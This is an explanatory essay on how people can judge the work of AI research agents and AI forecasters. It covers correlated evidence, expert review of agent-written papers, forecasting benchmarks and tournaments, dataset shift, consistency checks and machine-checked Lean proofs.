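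An eleventh checker could examine the shared assumption, if anyone has noticed it. But comparing studies in pairs may not reveal every shared assumption, because groups of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Suppose the parity rule applies to errors instead of symptoms, so that three studies each have an even chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when one, but not both, of the others is. Any two of them look unrelated, yet if any study is wrong, exactly two are.

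Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, describe a similar limit in medical research. A laboratory can test an image-analysis program once against known cases and then rely on it for that task, as it does with a blood analyser. An agent that chooses programs and combines their results faces a different task each time, so people still have to review the combination. The agent's recorded reasoning is usually too long for them to read. Lotz and Wenzel suggest that agents tie each step to a named source. This makes it quicker to check where a claim came from, but wouldn't necessarily reveal that ten sources rely on the same assumption.

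### Possible remedies

Drawing the dependencies is one way to avoid multiplying by mistake. A *Bayesian belief network* is a diagram with arrows from each claim to the claims that depend on it, and probabilities for each claim given the ones that point to it. In the diagram for the ten studies, each study would have an arrow from "the system is safe" and another from "the shared assumption is true". The calculation then gives 34 per cent, but it gives 0.1 per cent if nobody thinks to include the assumption.

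As early as 2015, *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* proposed using such networks to carry confidence from the evidence to the conclusion. It described confidence in safety cases as "still an open research field". Bowkis and colleagues mention a 2020 proposal to map correlated evidence in the same way.

A network also needs numbers that may be little better than guesses. After the ten studies, the chance that the system is unsafe is 8 per cent if the assumption has a 1 per cent chance of being false, and 34 per cent if it has a 10 per cent chance. Two reviewers who agree about every study could at least see from the diagram that their disagreement comes from this one number.

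Estimates based on past data can also mislead. One participant in the online discussion compared safety assessments to the models that banks used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. The modellers had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how likely loans were to fail together. When prices fell, the estimates were wrong everywhere at once, and better arithmetic would not have corrected them.

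Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that keep as much of the information as possible. People could read these more carefully, and there would be fewer possible dependencies between them. In the example, a single favourable study as informative as all ten would leave an 11 per cent chance that the system is unsafe, which is much better than 34 per cent but still above the 9 per cent floor.

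One proposal is to have an agent condense the studies, then score the result by how well another agent can use it to predict the conclusions of the original research. A summary that left out an important result would score poorly. But if the original papers share a false assumption, a faithful summary will repeat their mistake and still score well. If the agent instead picked the most important existing papers, people would have to trust its choice.

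The most practical suggestion is to test review methods on questions that people have already answered. Researchers could give agents problems that were solved after the agents' training data ends, or ask non-experts to judge work that experts can score. They could also test agents directly on predicting groups of related events, or have one team hide errors in a collection of papers for another to find. Such tests would show which methods catch the most errors. But they can only include questions that people have answered, and a method that works on those may still fail on a system more capable than any before it.

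### A case in which experts could check

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, \$3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

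Both reviewers rejected the work. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the other got 1, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had given up good ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the second paper, after a few signals failed, the agent concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". The agent combined the evidence wrongly, since each failed test could be correct without supporting so broad a conclusion. Nearly all the tests also used artificial changes to the data, so they shared a weakness.

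These experts easily saw that the research was bad, which is some evidence that AI-produced errors do not yet escape review. However, they had spent months on the same questions and knew what a good answer might look like. Ordinary reviewers are much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second round would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Neither of the agents' papers was convincing but wrong, so the test did not include the kind of error that most worries Bowkis and colleagues.

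Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. The researchers repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw many of the same failures.

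The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, though it mostly gave "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. It listed serious faults beside trivial ones, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again, as they needed to. A reviewer like this could help a person short of time if it can tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether it can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

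## Judging by results when the reasoning cannot be followed

The experts who rejected the agents' two papers could read every page of them, but nobody can read through all the calculations behind a weather forecast or a neural network's risk estimate. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *essentially epistemically opaque* to someone if, given their nature, they can't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. A computer may carry out a trillion operations in a second, and a person checking one operation a second would need more than 30,000 years to go through them.

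Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can still have good reason to believe such results. They build on Goldman's theory of *reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, most people trust their eyesight without being able to explain how it works.

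Durán and Formanek call their version *computational reliabilism*. They accept four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: tests of whether the program works correctly and matches the world, agreement between models that make different assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They had in mind simulations that scientists build from equations they understand. A network trained on hospital records has no such equations, so the case for its reliability must rest more on its past successes and failures.

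One objection to reliabilism is that any judgement falls into many groups of similar cases, and the theory doesn't specify which group's success rate to use. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998) called this the *generality problem*. For example, a doctor could look up how often the system has been right about all patients, about men over 70, or about men over 70 on steroids this winter. The first group is large but may not resemble her patient, while the last may contain only three people.

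Another objection is that a system's record of success can be circular. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel (2000) imagined a driver who never checks her petrol gauge against the tank. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, notes that the gauge was right again, and eventually decides that it is reliable. A hospital would do the same if it scored a diagnostic system against final diagnoses that doctors had copied from the system. The objection doesn't defeat computational reliabilism, but it means that a hospital needs outcomes that the system had no part in recording.

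### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 10 in 100 of the events given a 10 per cent chance occur. The Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues used in their debate trial, also rewards telling likely cases from unlikely ones. In symbols, it is the average of $(p-Y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $Y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is $q$, the expected score is

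$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A forecaster therefore does best by stating the probability she believes.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 patients live alone. As in the earlier example, 12 per cent of them come back as emergencies, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

| Estimates | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12% for those who live alone, 2% for the rest | Yes | 0.0368 |
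| 4% for everyone | Yes | 0.0384 |
| 0% for everyone | No | 0.0400 |

The first two sets of estimates are equally well calibrated, but only the first helps a doctor decide which patients to watch. A system that never warned about anybody would score only 9 per cent worse than the best of the three. With gaps this small, a hospital would need roughly 1,750 patients for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the first set is better than the second.

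### AI forecasters against skilled humans

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Superforecasters still led in October 2025, when the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In a later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the gap at 0.017 points and extrapolated that it would close in November 2026, give or take about a year.

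The gap between AI systems and superforecasters may have closed sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15 per cent, which is compatible with equal accuracy but also with a real human lead.

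The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticises the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. The firm has an obvious commercial interest, but the institute concedes the point about the age of the forecasts and has planned a new round.

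Good Judgment also suspects that models copy market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had done worse on these questions than the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten it. Even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck.

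A system that copies betting market prices will have an excellent forecasting record as long as there are prices to copy. A hospital could learn very little from that record about how well the system would judge its patients, because there are no betting market prices for their outcomes.

Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts contain information the market price lacks. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system on 1,610 market questions. It did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of its forecasts and the market price did better than the price alone. They also found that language models give probabilities too close to 50 per cent, such as 60 per cent for an event whose real chance is 85 per cent. A statistical correction fixes much of this, and someone with enough past forecasts could apply it without knowing what causes the error.

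Tournaments avoid stale human forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus had 173 bots answer 297 questions about events in the first five months of 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions. The table gives the score of a team of the best bots against the professionals, where zero means the two did equally well. The last result in the table comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

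| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead has almost disappeared, though in the summer four of them individually finished above every bot. Choosing the bots well also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

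On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, but he also thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance, which he did not think a year earlier.

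A builder who wants a long record quickly can test a bot on past events, but the bot may then find the outcome instead of predicting it. For *Programming Prescience* (2026), Dhawka, Wilson and Head interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning bots. Some worried about this kind of leak, and many had tested their bots piecemeal. If successful builders have trouble telling how good their own systems are, a buyer should be wary of any record of predictions that nobody logged before the events.

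### Skill at science and skill at forecasting it

A good record at one task may be weak evidence of skill at a similar one. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 into forecasting questions for six models. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2 per cent of the time when picking the technical approach behind an advance from four options, but 49.1 per cent of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen at all, which is worse than always answering "no". The dates it predicted for advances were also an average of 9.5 months too late.

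The yes-or-no figures cover events after the model's training data ended, but it also scored only about 50 per cent on earlier events, so difficulty in predicting the future can't fully explain its low score. Some of the false questions were altered versions of real findings, and telling these apart may take detailed knowledge of one paper. Letting models search older literature improved their forecasts but left a substantial gap. Even so, a model's skill at explaining mechanisms gives a laboratory no grounds for trusting it to say which projects will succeed.

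Good references also cannot replace a track record. In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 500 tasks, such as predicting which direction in AI research would gain momentum, using only papers published before a cutoff date. Claims made by agents built for research were easier to trace to evidence than those of simpler systems, but the agents' conclusions matched later developments only modestly better than those of a plain language model. Some agents cited relevant papers and then backed the wrong direction, an error that checking the citations would not have revealed.

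### Three hundred successes

Suppose a system has advised on 300 discharges and none ended in a death at home. If the true chance of a death is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

After about 300 discharges without a death, the 95 per cent upper bound on the death rate is about 1 per cent. A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year could have this record and still go on to have 100 deaths a year. The bound is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ discharges without a death, so the hospital would need about three million of them to lower it to one in a million.

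Aircraft engineers have long faced this problem, because some flight software must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) argued that nobody can establish this by testing. By the same formula, showing it by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Engineers who claim such low rates have to rely partly on arguments about how the software works, and those arguments can contain mistakes.

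The bound also assumes independent cases. If all 300 patients went home in a mild summer, the hospital can infer little from them about a winter with flu. Forecasts can also fail together. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Some experts think this may be a single large mistake that affected many forecasts. If so, the failures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be.

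### When a good record stops applying

A long and honestly kept record of a system's results can still be out of date. Suppose a system doesn't know which patients live alone, and so are at higher risk, and gives everyone a 4 per cent risk of emergency readmission. That is right on average while one patient in five lives alone. Then a local care home closes, and the share living alone rises to one in two. The average risk is now 7 per cent, but the system's data look the same as before. The hospital would need about 320 more discharges to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise, and about 22 of those patients would return as emergencies.

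*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case at the University of Michigan's hospital. Staff switched off a sepsis alarm in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the alarm was going off without good reason. They knew about the pandemic, but a change that nobody can see will show up only in the results.

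The results of some forecasts come too late to be useful. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking an AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It answered 7 per cent and gave sensible reasons, such as the large number of cold viruses. Nobody can score this until 2040, and even then one outcome will hardly show whether 7 per cent was a better estimate than 20. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts this long. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

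Decision-makers also want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's post on the forecasting agenda reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead. If one party tends to win elections during recessions, "the economy will be weak if they win" can be true even if their policies help. The post suggests having an AI system forecast every combination of ten relevant variables, so that a user can compare cases that differ only in who wins. This would remove the distortion from those ten variables, but not from any that the list omits.

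Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for tests of this kind in research on AI systems that model people. A negotiation assistant may learn from old transcripts that agreement tends to follow a concession, but people may concede when they already expect agreement, so the pattern doesn't establish that conceding would help. In a proper test, researchers assign the move, have the system forecast the other person's response, and compare the forecast with what the person does. Among 113 works, Jiang and Wang found only two whose main evaluation did this. In one, on an educational game, a change that improved predictions of what learners would do next led to a worse choice of teaching policy.

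Forecasts can also change the outcomes used to score them. Suppose a system correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 30 per cent risk of returning to hospital if they get no extra care. The hospital sends nurses to visit them, which halves the risk, and 15 come back. The system now appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital lowers the estimates to match and cancels the visits, about 30 will come back.

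The opposite case, in which a forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicts, is worse because the record looks good. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients whom a model predicts will die anyway, more of those patients will die, and the model will appear accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse this possibility in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). Someone who checks only the model's accuracy after the hospital adopts it would have no reason to object. Comparison with similar patients whose doctors never saw the forecast could reveal the harm, if the hospital kept such a group. Without one, the hospital faces a version of the selective labels problem, in which decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

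### Looking for contradictions

If no outcomes are available, a person can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and they got GPT-4 to forecast that a sporting record would get worse in later years, which a record can't do. They also found an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a serious crime to his history. A person can see that something is wrong in each case without knowing the right evaluation, record or bail decision.

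In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured how inconsistent a system's forecasts were by the guaranteed loss to someone who bet on them. Suppose a system gives each of two candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning an election that only one can win. Someone who trusted these forecasts would pay 60 cents for a ticket on each candidate that returns \$1 if that candidate wins. He would spend \$1.20 and collect at most \$1. More consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores once the results were in, so the consistency measure gave some indication of accuracy before the results were known.

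That relationship could weaken if developers trained their systems to pass the tests, since it is easier to make a system consistent than accurate. The discharge system that has no data on who lives alone could be perfectly consistent. It might give the same answer however a doctor phrased the question, never put the risk of return within seven days above the risk within thirty, and always make the chances of returning and not returning add up to 100 per cent. Its estimates for patients who live alone would still be wrong, and the tests would miss the error because leaving out a variable doesn't make the system's answers contradict each other.

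A failed test also doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. Some tests depend on factual assumptions as well as logic. Logic requires probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, but "an extra warning sign should raise the risk" is a medical claim, and interactions can make it false. For example, a high white-cell count is less alarming after steroids, so a system may be correct to lower its estimate of infection when told about the steroids. Marking this as an inconsistency would penalise the system for accounting for an interaction.

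### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics allows a stronger kind of check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks the steps, so a person can be confident that a theorem follows from its assumptions without understanding the proof or knowing whether the model that wrote it is reliable. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without such a proof could contain errors.

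Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose still need human readers. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), a test of AI systems on ten unpublished research problems, uses about 30 expert referees to grade the solutions. Refereeing one long manuscript can take weeks, so refereeing 722 would take a great deal of work.

With a Lean proof, people mainly have to check the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. They have to check it carefully, because Lean confirms only what the statement literally means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every patient who meets certain conditions is safe to go home, but by mistake lists the conditions as being under 18 *and* over 65. No patient meets both, so there can be no counterexample, and Lean will accept a proof of the statement. Definitions can cause subtler errors by making a familiar-looking formula mean something its author didn't intend.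 In Lean's standard library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers.

For a judgement about a patient, this translation is most of the difficulty. A software company could prove that its program never recommends a dose above the limit in its table for a patient's weight and age, and a hospital could verify the proof in minutes. But the right limit may also depend on how well the patient's kidneys work. If the table doesn't include kidney function, a recommended dose may be dangerous even though the proof is correct.
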